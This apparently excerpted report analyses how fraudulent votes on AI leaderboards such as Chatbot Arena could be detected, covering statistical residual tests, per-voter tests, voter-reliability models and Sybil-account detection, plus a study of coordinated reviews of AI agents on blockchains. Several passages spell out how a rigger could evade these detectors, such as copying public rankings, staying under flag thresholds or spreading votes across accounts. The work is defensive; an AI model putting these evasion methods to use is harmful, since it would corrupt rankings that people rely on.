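If the attacker spreads the votes over three months, the model's win rate rises only from 55% to 56.5%. The standard error is now 71.6 wins, and *z* is 4.4 for the whole period. On an average day, the attacker would add about eight false wins to 222 honest votes, an excess of only half a standard error. Sorting the votes by opponent wouldn't help either. If the false votes are spread evenly among the 128 opponents, the excess against each is about 0.4 standard errors.

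A *z* of 4.4 would still be impressive, since chance alone would rarely produce it. But the calculation assumes that the analyst knows the honest win rate is exactly 55%. If that figure has a standard error of its own, the evidence weakens:

| Standard error of the honest win rate | *z* for the one-day attack | *z* for the three-month attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 points | 17 | 2.5 |
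| 1 point | 15 | 1.4 |
| 2 points | 11 | 0.7 |
| 5 points | 5 | 0.3 |

The false votes raise the model's score by about 11 points in both attacks. The one-day attack stands out even if the honest rate is quite uncertain, but to detect the three-month attack, the analyst has to know that rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

### Why honest win rates change

The most obvious reason a model's win rate falls is that stronger models join the arena. The average rating of models in Chatbot Arena's battles rose 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). A model that won half its battles against average opponents at the start would have won only about 20% by the end without getting any worse. The Bradley-Terry formula corrects for stronger opponents, but Bakshi and colleagues found that it does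 so less accurately when the new model is another version of the same model.

The mix of voters also changes, and different groups prefer different models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* compares an overall ranking of 52 models with rankings for separate language families. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places, and Grok-4, one of those five, came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this variation is noise, because the comparison includes groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than one per model.

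Smaller differences would be enough to hide or imitate a slow attack. Suppose a model's win rate is ten points higher in Chinese than in other languages. If the Chinese share of votes rises by 15 points, the model's overall win rate rises by 1.5 points, as much as it would from 696 false wins spread over three months. The mix of languages usually changes more slowly than that. At the rate the English share fell between 2023 and 2025, a 15-point shift would take most of a year, but news of a model's launch could bring in many voters from one country within days. Sorting votes by language solves this problem, as long as each language has enough votes for its own baseline.

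Voters' standards rise as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The rise was still 1.90 points a month when the researchers followed the same voters over time, using scrambled network addresses to identify them, and 1.63 points when they adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. This suggests that pickier newcomers and harder questions don't fully explain the rise. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The most likely explanation is that people got used to better models, although the data don't show which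 other models each person had tried.

The order of the models was much more stable. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. This share had no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). In 2023 it had fallen as much as 9.4 points below its May level, but few people were voting then.

The effect of rising standards on a residual test depends on how the analyst counts "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues counted each one as half a win for each model when calculating ratings, so every extra "both are bad" vote pulls win rates towards 50%. At the rate of increase they measured in 2024, a model with a 55% win rate would lose about half a percentage point in three months, which would hide nearly a third of the effect of the 696 false wins. A model with a 45% win rate would gain about the same amount and look slightly suspicious.

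The analyst can avoid this by using only votes with a winner. Even then, the standard error of 0.13 points a month leaves a margin of about ±0.8 points over three months for all pairs together. Individual pairs could have changed more, in opposite directions.

Votes in the same week also tended to move together, perhaps because of news events or temporary changes to the site. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error of their 1.71-point estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18. If the standard errors in the 696-vote example grew by the same factor, the one-day attack would fall from 18 standard errors to 7 and the three-month attack from 4.4 to 1.7. This is a rough guide, because the adjustment was for "both are bad" votes and shared weekly changes matter more in a very large dataset.

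Starting on 7 August 2024, daily traffic rose from about 5,800 battles to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped. A test for unusual days would probably flag that week, but the log doesn't show whether the surge came from new visitors, bots or something else.

Some of these changes affect all models in a similar way, so the analyst can measure them on models that nobody suspects and subtract them. Chen and colleagues tried this with 18 unchanged models. "Both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month on these models' pairs. After they subtracted the monthly changes on other models' pairs, the average rise was 0.19 points, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Subtraction also can't correct for a change that favours a single model, such as an influx of voters who speak the language it handles best.

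### Thousands of comparisons

A residual test run on every pair of models every day can produce many false positives. An arena with 129 models has 8,256 possible pairs, which makes 743,040 combinations of pair and day over 90 days. Even if every vote were honest and every prediction correct, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 37,000 of them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the analyst sets the threshold as follows:

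| What the analyst tests | Number of tests | *z* needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's three-month total | 129 | 3.6 |
| Each model on each day | 11,610 | 4.6 |
| Each pair on each day | 743,040 | 5.4 |

The one-day attack easily exceeds the threshold for testing each model on each day. The three-month attack would exceed the threshold for totals only if the analyst had an almost perfect estimate of the honest win rate.

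Finer groups also contain fewer votes. A model with 20,000 votes over 90 days and 128 opponents averages fewer than two votes per opponent per day, and no result from two votes could be convincing. The formula for *z* is also unreliable for such small groups, so the analyst would need exact probabilities. It makes more sense to start with each model's results by day and by language, and look at opponents and prompts only after something stands out.

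The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the results. For almost any model, trying enough ways of sorting prompts will eventually produce a group in which it does surprisingly well. Even well-chosen groups may not expose the strategic prompting described in *Leaderboard Hacking*, because a model that is good at a category of prompts can win there as often as predicted. The analyst would have to look at the mix of prompts instead.

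A large residual can also have an innocent cause that the correction doesn't cover. If a puzzle becomes popular online and thousands of people paste it into the arena, a model that solves it may win most of those votes in a single day. The votes would be honest but far from independent. An analyst could check for this by removing repeated prompts and running the test again.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a systematic residual test for fraud on real arena votes. The review of Audar's 91 wins in 92 battles was an informal check of one model on one day. Bakshi and colleagues compared real votes with Bradley-Terry predictions, and Chen and colleagues followed votes on the same pairs over time, but neither team was looking for fraud.

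Outsiders could try such a test on the public log that Chen and colleagues used, which contains about 1.8 million battles up to August 2024. It gives the models, result, time and language of each battle, and labels prompts for features such as code and mathematics. It doesn't include the prompts, but it flags those that recur very often, so an analyst could exclude them to check whether a popular puzzle explains a result. Researchers could add known false votes to the log to see how many the test finds, then run it on the unaltered log to estimate how often honest changes in voting trigger it. That estimate would be rough, since nobody knows whether the original votes were all honest.

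## Tests that flag individual voters

When an attacker spreads 696 false votes over three months, as in the earlier example, no single day or opponent looks unusual. The pattern is much easier to find if the operator groups the votes by user. Suppose one account votes for the same model in 30 out of 30 battles, while other people choose that model 55% of the time. An honest voter with average tastes would do that about once in 60 million attempts.

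Chatbot Arena's founders published a test of individual voters in 2024, and other researchers have since proposed several more. The 2024 test would not flag this account.

### From one vote to a running total

The test that Chiang and colleagues published treats each IP address as one user and compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. By a fixed numbering, one model in each pair comes first and the other second. A vote for the second model counts as 1 and a vote for the first as 0. If *n* people have already voted on the pair, the p-value of a new vote is

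$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of earlier votes at least as high as the new one}}{n + 1}$$

Suppose 99 people have voted on a pair and 40 of them chose the second model. Another vote for the second model has a p-value of (1 + 40)/100, or 0.41. A vote for the first model counts as 0, and all 99 earlier votes are at least that high, so its p-value is (1 + 99)/100, or 1.

The test then combines a user's first *j* votes with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

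$$M_j = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each vote adds 2 on average, and the total follows a chi-square distribution with 2*j* degrees of freedom. A total far above 2*j* means the user has repeatedly made unusual choices.

The software checks the total at five points within a user's first 100 votes, chosen at random so that nobody can prepare for a check. Because each check could raise a false alarm, each uses a fifth of the acceptable error rate. With an overall rate of 10%, each check has a rate of 2%, and the total needed for a flag is 7.8 after one vote, 35 after ten and 243 after a hundred.

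Most users vote too rarely for this to matter. The January 2024 data contained 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 votes each. For a user with three votes, the chance that any of the five checks falls on one of those votes is only about one in seven.

### Backing a model that often wins

Under Fisher's formula, each vote should add 2 on average, but votes with only two possible outcomes usually add much less. A vote for the first model adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A vote for the second adds −2 ln *q*, where *q* is the share of earlier voters who chose it. This exceeds 2 only if *q* is below 1/e, or 36.8%. On the Arena scale, a 36.8% win rate corresponds to a deficit of 94 points.

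A user can therefore back a model that normally wins more than 37% of its battles every single time, and the total will fall further below the threshold with each vote. Because the checks stop after 100 votes, even somewhat weaker models are safe to back:

| Votes at the check | Total needed for a flag | The test flags constant backing only if the model normally wins less than | Deficit in Arena points |
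|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 2% | 676 |
| 10 | 35 | 17% | 271 |
| 30 | 85 | 24% | 196 |
| 100 | 243 | 30% | 150 |
| Long run | 2 per vote | 37% | 94 |

These figures apply when the model comes second in all its pairs. If it comes first, votes for it never raise the total.

The account from the opening example adds at most 1.2 to its total with each vote, so after 100 votes the total is about 120, half the test's threshold. An attacker trying to lift a model from second place to first is equally hard to flag, because nearly all of the model's opponents are weaker and the leader is usually only a few points stronger. The test works better against someone who always votes for a model 300 points weaker than its opponents. That voter's total would pass the threshold within ten votes.

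The test is also weak for new models, because the p-value can't fall below 1/(*n* + 1) when a pair has *n* earlier votes. A model with 1,000 votes spread over 128 opponents has about eight votes per pair, so even the most surprising vote has a p-value of about 0.11. An operator could avoid this limit by taking *q* from the Bradley-Terry prediction.

The printed formula should rarely flag even a person who votes by flipping a coin. Such a person adds about 1.2 to the score per vote on pairs where one model wins 90% of the time. The researchers caught some careless voters in their trial, so their software may have scored votes differently, perhaps by screen position or with ties as a third outcome.

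A small change would repair the formula. The software could draw the p-value at random between 0 and *q* when a user votes for the second model, and between *q* and 1 when the user votes for the first. P-values from honest voters would then spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Fisher's method requires. The account from the opening example would add an average of 3.2 to its test statistic per vote and reach the threshold after about 15 votes. A second test with the order of the models reversed would cover targets that come first.

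### How many flags would be right

In the trial described in the first section, the test caught 52% of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged 4% of the normal ones. The paper's true positive rate of 90% is apparently the share of flagged users who were anomalous. Its true negative rate of "60-70%" seems to be the share of cleared users who were normal, which was 24 out of 36, or 67%. The true negative rate is usually defined as the share of normal users whom the test cleared, which was 24 out of 25, or 96%.

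The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate π, the share of users who are anomalous before any testing. If the test catches a share *s* of anomalous users and flags a share *f* of honest ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}$$

The trial's figure for *f* rests on one mistake among 25 honest users, which is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.1% to 20%. With *s* at 52%, that range makes an enormous difference:

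| Share of users who are anomalous | Flags that are right if *f* = 0.1% | If *f* = 4% | If *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the trial) | 99.8% | 93% | 72% |
| 10% | 98% | 59% | 22% |
| 1% | 84% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 34% | 1% | 0.3% |

An arena could tolerate some wrong flags if it only ignored the flagged votes. To ban someone or accuse a lab, it would need far better odds than 12%. But even ignoring votes moves the ranking towards the majority's taste, because the honest users whom the test flags are mostly people who disagree with the crowd.

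An operator can also directly limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong. Xu and Xiong (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, developed a way to do this for crowdsourced rankings. Their method flags people who favour an answer because of its position, and the operator doesn't need to know in advance how many there are. With a limit of 10%, no more than about ten of every hundred flags should be wrong on average. The limit holds only if the method describes honest voters correctly, so it doesn't protect people with unusual but sincere tastes.

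The trial provides little evidence about whether the test would catch riggers, because its anomalous users were spammers. Chiang and colleagues explained that the users the test missed had behaved abnormally only some of the time, which a competent rigger would do on purpose.

### A likelihood test

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a second test. The operator estimates from past votes how likely an honest user is to vote for each model. It then multiplies these probabilities over all of a user's votes to get the likelihood *L*, and calculates

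$$T = -2 \ln L$$

Less likely choices give a higher *T*. To set a threshold, the operator simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and calculates *T* for each. If fewer than 1% of them score as high as the real user, the test flags that user.

This method can miss a user who always votes for the more popular model. Suppose honest users choose A over B 60% of the time, and one user chooses A in all 100 battles. That is the most probable single sequence of votes, so it has the lowest possible *T* and a p-value of 1, even though an honest user would choose A only about 60 times. To catch this user, the operator would need to compare the number of votes for A with the expected number as well, or treat a very low *T* as suspicious too.

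The researchers tried the test on an attacker who always votes for the target and picks at random when the target is absent. The test detected the attacker from the random votes, and it needs fewer of them when battles are more predictable. If every battle has a favourite that honest voters choose 75% of the time, about 33 random votes give the test an 80% chance of flagging the user. That number rises to about 240 if honest voters choose the favourite only 60% of the time.

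The attacker can avoid this by using the public scores. If the scores imply that honest voters would choose C over D 70% of the time, the attacker votes for C in 70% of those battles. The filler votes then look like everyone else's. Only the votes for the target remain unusual, and with 129 models appearing equally often, the target is in fewer than 2% of battles.

This disguise does not weaken the attack. Min and colleagues simulated 20,000 battles alongside 20,000 votes from other users. An attacker who imitated the public ranking when the target was absent raised the target five places on average, as did one who abstained from those battles. An attacker who voted at random in them raised it only three places.

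### Publishing slightly altered scores

To catch imitators, the same paper suggests that the operator add random noise to the scores it publishes and keep the true ones private. Honest users judge the answers themselves, so their votes follow the true scores, while an imitator's votes follow the published ones. The operator can then calculate how probable a user's votes are under each set of scores and take the ratio. By a theorem of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, no other test with the same false-positive rate is more likely to catch the imitator.

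Small alterations leave very little to detect, however. Suppose two models are equally strong and the altered scores put one ahead. The table shows how many votes the operator would need from one imitator for an 80% chance of detection, with a 1% false-positive rate and an error of this size in every battle:

| Error in the published gap | How often the imitator picks the wrong favourite | Votes needed |
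|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 12,000 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 3,000 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 490 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 125 |

Few users cast that many votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release in which the longest single session had 118 votes, although one user can have many sessions.

Score alterations large enough to work would make the leaderboard's ranking wrong. To produce typical errors of 50 points in the gaps between models, the operator would have to shift each score by about 35 points, but adjacent models near the top of Arena's ranking are only about 3 points apart. The researchers also found that larger noise improved detection but changed the order of the models significantly. Buyers would be relying on the wrong order, and prediction markets would be paying out on it.

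If the operator gave each user a different set of altered scores, an attacker with many accounts could average them to cancel out most of the noise. An attacker could also ignore the scores and ask a language model to pick the better answer in every battle that doesn't include the target model. Those votes would follow the real quality of the answers, so altered scores would not expose them. The paper concedes that nothing would stop a rich attacker from hiring many people to cast mostly genuine votes.

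### Estimating each voter's reliability

Companies that pay people to label data online have long had to deal with careless workers. In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and each worker's error rates together. It starts with the majority's answers, measures how often each worker departs from them, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the reliable workers, and repeats until the estimates settle.

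The method needs several people to judge the same item, but an arena battle usually gets a single vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records one exception, the video arenas, which in August 2025 became the first to let several people vote on the same pair of results. By March 2026, Arena had restricted those votes to the person who wrote the prompt as well.

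A later model, Crowd-BT, combines worker reliability with the Bradley-Terry formula, so voters don't have to judge the same battles. Each voter *k* has a probability η of following the true preference and otherwise votes the opposite way:

$$P(k \text{ votes for } A \text{ over } B) = \eta_k P(A \text{ beats } B) + (1 - \eta_k) P(B \text{ beats } A)$$

If A should win 64% of the time, a voter with η = 1 chooses A 64% of the time, one with η = 0.5 does so 50% of the time, and one with η = 0 does so 36% of the time.

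Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, designed a similar model for AI arenas. They multiply the difference in strength by an ability θ that belongs to the voter:

$$P(k \text{ votes for } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k (R_A - R_B)}}$$

If a typical voter has ability 1 and model A leads its opponent by 100 points, the typical voter chooses A 64% of the time, and a voter with twice the ability chooses it 76% of the time. A voter with ability zero chooses at random, and one with negative ability tends to prefer the weaker model. The software estimates the models' strengths and the voters' abilities together. The operator can then warn or exclude voters whose ability is negative or too low.

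The votes alone can't determine which end of the ranking is the top, because flipping the sign of every model's strength and every voter's ability leaves the formula's fit unchanged. Liu and colleagues settle this by requiring the abilities to add up to a positive number, which amounts to assuming that most voters are responsible. Someone who controlled enough accounts could break that assumption.

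In simulations with four kinds of disruptive voter, the method identified anomalous voters and cut the inconsistency of the scores to 30% of that under traditional Elo. Elo is a weak baseline because its scores depend on the order of the votes. Arena had already replaced it with Bradley-Terry, which doesn't have that problem.

The statistical model's greatest weakness is that it measures agreement with the ranking. An attacker who always votes for the second-placed model of 129 would be choosing the stronger model in 127 of the 128 possible match-ups, and so would get an exceptionally high ability estimate. Votes from able voters also have more influence on the scores, so the attacker's false votes against the leader would count for more than honest ones. The paper also suggests rewarding voters in proportion to their ability, which would benefit this attacker. An attacker who promotes a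 model near the bottom, however, would get a negative ability estimate and stand out.

The method also sets aside voters with few votes until they have cast more. This is sensible because two or three votes are too few to estimate a person's reliability, but it would have excluded most of Chatbot Arena's early voters, who averaged 2.7 votes each.

### Circular preferences

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made a circle. In the twentieth century, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith used such circles to measure how consistent a judge is. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, applied their measure to language models that decide who should get housing or emergency care first. If a judge has compared every pair of *n* items and item *i* won *s*ᵢ times, the number of circles is

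$$T_n = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of circles to the largest number possible. It is 1 for a judge with no circles. A judge who flips coins makes circles in a quarter of all triples, which brings the coefficient close to zero when there are many items.

When a judge has compared only some of the pairs, an analyst can still check the triples in which the judge compared all three pairs. An arena voter completes very few such triples. With 129 models and random pairings, even 118 votes would produce only about one. A circle in an arena may also be reasonable, since each battle has a different prompt. A voter can prefer A to B for code, B to C for poetry and C to A for translation.

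With thousands of votes from one account, the measure could help find people who click at random. It would not catch a rigger who works from a fixed list of favourites, because votes that follow such a list contain no circles. Pokharel and colleagues point out that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

### Checking after every vote

Five random checks are a crude way to monitor a voter over time. Chiang and colleagues suggested a more rigorous method based on e-values, which work like the winnings from a series of fair bets that the voter is not honest.

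Take the account from the opening example, and assume that an honest user would choose the target 55% of the time. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and bets that this user chooses the target 90% of the time. After each vote for the target, it multiplies the stake by 0.9/0.55, or 1.64. After each vote against the target, it multiplies by 0.1/0.45, or 0.22. If the user is honest, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

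$$0.55 \times \frac{0.9}{0.55} + 0.45 \times \frac{0.1}{0.45} = 1$$

Because the bets are fair, the chance that an honest user's stake ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, even if the operator checks after every vote. The account would reach 1,000 after 15 consecutive votes for the target. With 90,051 users, a threshold of 90,051 keeps the expected number of honest users flagged at or below one, and the account would reach that threshold after 24 consecutive votes for the target.

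In practice, the operator doesn't know which model an attacker is promoting. It can place a separate bet on each of 129 models and average the stakes, which is still a fair bet. That raises the number of votes needed from 24 to 34.

Chiang and colleagues reported, without giving details, that the e-value methods they tried had little power to detect anomalous users. The choice of bet may have caused the low power. The anomalous users in their trial were spammers, and a bet that a user is loyal to one model gains nothing from a spammer who clicks at random.

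A voter who consistently favors the target may be honest. In this example, the stake tends to shrink for someone who sincerely prefers the target 70% of the time, but it grows for anyone who prefers it more than about 75% of the time. People with narrow interests could exceed that. In the comparison by topic described earlier, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat on 96.7% of requests for Python games, so someone who only made such requests would honestly choose GPT-4 almost every time. To avoid flagging such voters, the operator would have to predict each vote from the kind of prompt as well as from the two models.

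The predictions should also account for earlier votes in the same session. According to LMArena, when a user continues after voting, both models in the next battle receive the winning answer as context. Its analysts found that two Gemini models tended to do better when the earlier answers came from Gemini models. An honest vote for Gemini can therefore make another vote for Gemini more likely. This breaks the assumption of independent votes in both Fisher's method and the likelihood test. E-values remain valid if each prediction accounts for the earlier votes.

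Even a perfect test of individual users only limits how many votes one account can safely cast. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* expresses the cost of an attack with *N* actions and a limit of *m* actions per account as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil \times \text{cost per account} + N \times \text{cost per action} + \text{cost of recognising the target}$$

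The researchers estimate that the last item would cost $440. If the operator flags an account after 34 votes for the target, an attacker who knows this can cast 33 from each account. The 696 votes in the earlier simulation would then take 22 accounts.

### What Arena discloses about its own checks

Arena filters votes in several ways, but it describes some of the filters much more fully than others. Arena's changelog gives these details:

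| Date | Filter | Votes affected |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts (the top 0.5%) | About 10% |
| 14 July 2025 | Removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering | Less than 4% |
| 17 September 2025 | Removes votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" | Not stated |

In its entry for September, Arena doesn't explain which test it uses, where it sets the threshold or how many honest users it expects to flag by mistake. Arena says it aims to remove "arbitrary" votes, which suggests a filter for careless voters. Such a filter might catch an attacker who votes at random when the target model is absent, but it could easily miss one who imitates the crowd.

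In January 2026, Arena began applying its data-quality filters more consistently to all votes, and reported minimal changes to the rankings. That could mean there were few bad votes to remove, or that the filters miss the harmful ones. Outsiders can't tell which, because the released votes don't identify users. Arena's policy also doesn't describe any test of individual voters.

Sites have good reason to keep their detection methods secret. In *more voting anomalies* (2009), the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow announced a daily check that cancelled votes with patterns too far outside the norm. The site was deliberately "coy" about the method because it didn't want users "optimizing around the various checks". This is a real danger for the 2024 test, because anyone can work out from its formula which models are safe to vote for.

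An arena can disclose the kinds of evidence it uses while keeping the exact rules secret. TTS Arena compares computer-generated English speech and is separate from the Arabic arena discussed earlier. It tells voters that it scores each vote for risk based on the vote's timing, voting patterns, and device and network signals. It also requires an account at least 30 days old.

Arena could report what its filter removes without revealing how the filter works. It could publish the number of users and votes it removed each month and how much each model's score changed as a result, which would be of little use to an attacker. It could also add simulated riggers to a private copy of its logs and report how many the filter caught. That would give outsiders their first estimate of how well the filter works against someone trying to avoid it.

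## Finding many accounts run by one person

A test that flags an account after 34 votes for one model still lets an attacker cast 696 false votes from 22 accounts. If the operator knew that one person ran all 22, it could treat them as a single voter, and the same test would flag the group at its 34th vote. Linking accounts can therefore prevent more false votes than applying a stricter test to each account.

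### Why extra identities are hard to rule out

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proved that without a trusted authority on identity, a network cannot stop one participant from posing as many, except under unrealistic conditions. In the proof, a computer receives messages from strangers and must determine which of them are different people. It can test the strangers itself or rely on those it has already accepted.

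To test whether accounts belong to different people, a system has to set a task that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 100 times that machine's power can pass as 100 people. Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, even a weak attacker can create unlimited identities by solving one puzzle after another.

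Vouching has similar problems. Suppose the network accepts any newcomer whom *q* members vouch for. An attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Members also have to test newcomers at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker with the resources for one identity can present a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities.

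Arena's voters arrive at different times and use very different machines, so a puzzle can make each account take computing work to create but cannot limit the number of accounts. Arena's central operator could act as the authority, but it would need a way to tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity.

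Many sites rely on outside organisations to tell users apart, often without their operators realising it. A site that identifies users by network address depends on the organisations that assign addresses, and Douceur warned that a change in how they assign them could undermine the site's security. The 2024 test of individual voters, which relied on addresses, would count everyone in an office with a shared address as one voter, and a person who switches from home internet to a phone network as two.

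### Trust graphs

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) bases its defence on trust between people, which is harder to fake than an account. It represents accounts as points in a network, with a line between any two whose owners know and trust each other. An attacker can create a million accounts and connect them to one another, but has to fool a real person to get each connection to an honest account. These connections to honest accounts are called attack edges.

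An honest account and a stranger each trace a path of fixed length through the network, and the honest account accepts the stranger if the two paths cross. Every honest account forwards paths by a fixed rule, so paths that arrive along the same line also leave along the same line. Paths from fake accounts therefore merge once they cross the same attack edge, and the honest account accepts at most one account for each step of the merged path. With *g* attack edges and paths of *w* steps, an honest account will very probably accept at most *g* × *w* fakes.

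In experiments with a network of one million accounts, *w* was roughly 2,000. An attacker with ten attack edges could then get at most 20,000 fake accounts accepted, or 2% of the network's size, even after creating 20 million.

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, adapted the idea for a company that can see its whole network. Their method, SybilRank, starts with accounts that staff have checked by hand and divides a fixed amount of "trust" among them. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends, so account *v* receives

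$$T_{\text{new}}(v) = \sum_{u \text{ is a friend of } v} \frac{T(u)}{\text{number of friends of } u}$$

After enough rounds, trust would spread through the whole network in proportion to each account's number of friends. SybilRank stops before much trust has crossed the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, ranks the accounts, and sends the lowest-ranked ones to human reviewers.

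The researchers ran SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users, and inspected samples of the results. The 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were all fake, as were about 90% of the lowest-ranked 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported were fake. The researchers estimated that Tuenti's staff could find 180,000 fakes in 570 hours using the ranking, or in 10,300 hours using user reports.

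Higher up the list, the share of fake accounts fell quickly to about 50% and then 10%, because some fakes had befriended many real users. Tuenti did not let the researchers publish the total number of fakes, so outsiders cannot tell how many SybilRank missed.

Boshmaf (2016) describes a later system, Íntegro, that predicts which real users are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts and gives those users' connections less weight. At Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times that of SybilRank. Results also depend on the network. Tuenti required an invitation to join, so every fake had at least one connection. Cao and colleagues report that 70% of the fakes found in one study of the Chinese network Renren had no connections to other fakes.

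Arena has no friend lists for its voters. It could get them by requiring a social-network login and requesting access to voters' contacts, but that is a lot to ask of someone who wants to compare two chatbots.

### Accounts that act in step

Doing the same things at the same times can also expose fake accounts. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looked for purchased "likes" on Facebook using only who had liked which page and when. It searches for groups of users who liked the same pages, with the group's likes for each page falling within a short period.

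If two people like the same ten pages, each on random days of the year, the chance that all ten dates match is about 1 in 4 × 10²⁵. Real behaviour is less random, since a news story can send thousands of people to the same page in an afternoon. A long series of matches on obscure pages is therefore much better evidence than a few matches on popular ones.

Other methods compare accounts two at a time. They count the actions that match in both target and time, then divide by the number of distinct actions the two accounts took. If each account took ten actions and eight matched, the similarity is 8/12, or 67%. They then group similar accounts. Sellers of fake likes can weaken these signals by spreading the likes over a longer period.

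A third family of methods can do without timing. It looks for an unusually dense block, meaning a small set of accounts with many links to the same small set of targets. A simple measure is

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{links between the accounts and targets in the block}}{\text{number of accounts} + \text{number of targets in the block}}$$

The software starts with the whole network, repeatedly removes the account or target with the fewest remaining links, and keeps the densest block it finds. It can give links to popular targets less weight, so that liking those targets does little to hide fake accounts. A dense block may still be a legitimate group, such as a fan club or a company's staff.

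### Reviews of AI agents on three blockchains

A 2026 study of ERC-8004, another rating system for AI, shows how much these methods can flag. ERC-8004 is a standard for publicly registering and rating AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for users or other agents. The records are on blockchains, so anyone can read them. An agent's owner may not rate it from the wallet it is registered to (a wallet is the blockchain equivalent of an account), but can open another wallet and rate it from there.

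In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so the researchers traced who first sent each reviewer that currency. They flagged reviewers whose first funding led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
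| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews if these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee to post a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Some of the groups look highly coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents. The paper's figures imply that these reviewers covered about 45% of the possible reviewer-agent pairs in the group. The figure for the whole blockchain is 1.3%.

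The abstract says that all the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", a stronger claim than the funding rule supports. The rule excludes money from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but an exchange or an employer can also pay many unrelated people from an ordinary wallet. An honest service that automatically tests agents could also use several wallets.

Removing the flagged reviews also had mixed effects on scores. If the flagged reviewers were mainly promoting agents, removing their reviews should lower those agents' scores. Among agents that still had other reviews, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, rose by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed on Base. Some of the flagged reviewers may have been attacking rivals, and others may not have been trying to influence anyone.

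The payment records also leave doubt about whether the flagged reviews are fake. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 reviews that cited proof of payment, or 93%, about the same share as for reviews without proof. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such proof is no sign of a genuine review, because nobody checks it. Yet they found that 669 reviews on Base cited codes that match real transactions, so at least about 600 of the flagged reviews refer to payments that took place. The reviewers could have been real customers, the operator could have been paying itself, or someone could have copied the codes.

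### Checking a flag without a known culprit

Xiong and colleagues had no confirmed culprits to compare with their flags, and an arena would have the same problem. A platform's staff can inspect random samples by hand, as the Tuenti researchers did, to estimate how many flags are right. This works only if the inspectors can recognise a fake, which is easier with a social profile than with a handful of votes.

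Investigators can also link accounts with one kind of evidence and check the link with another. On Base, one operator had funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet posted ten reviews with a score of 100, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. The researchers had linked these wallets only by their funding, so the matching reviews are separate evidence that one operator ran them. But this group was the largest of its kind and was chosen as an example. A fairer check would compare random flagged groups with random groups of unflagged reviewers.

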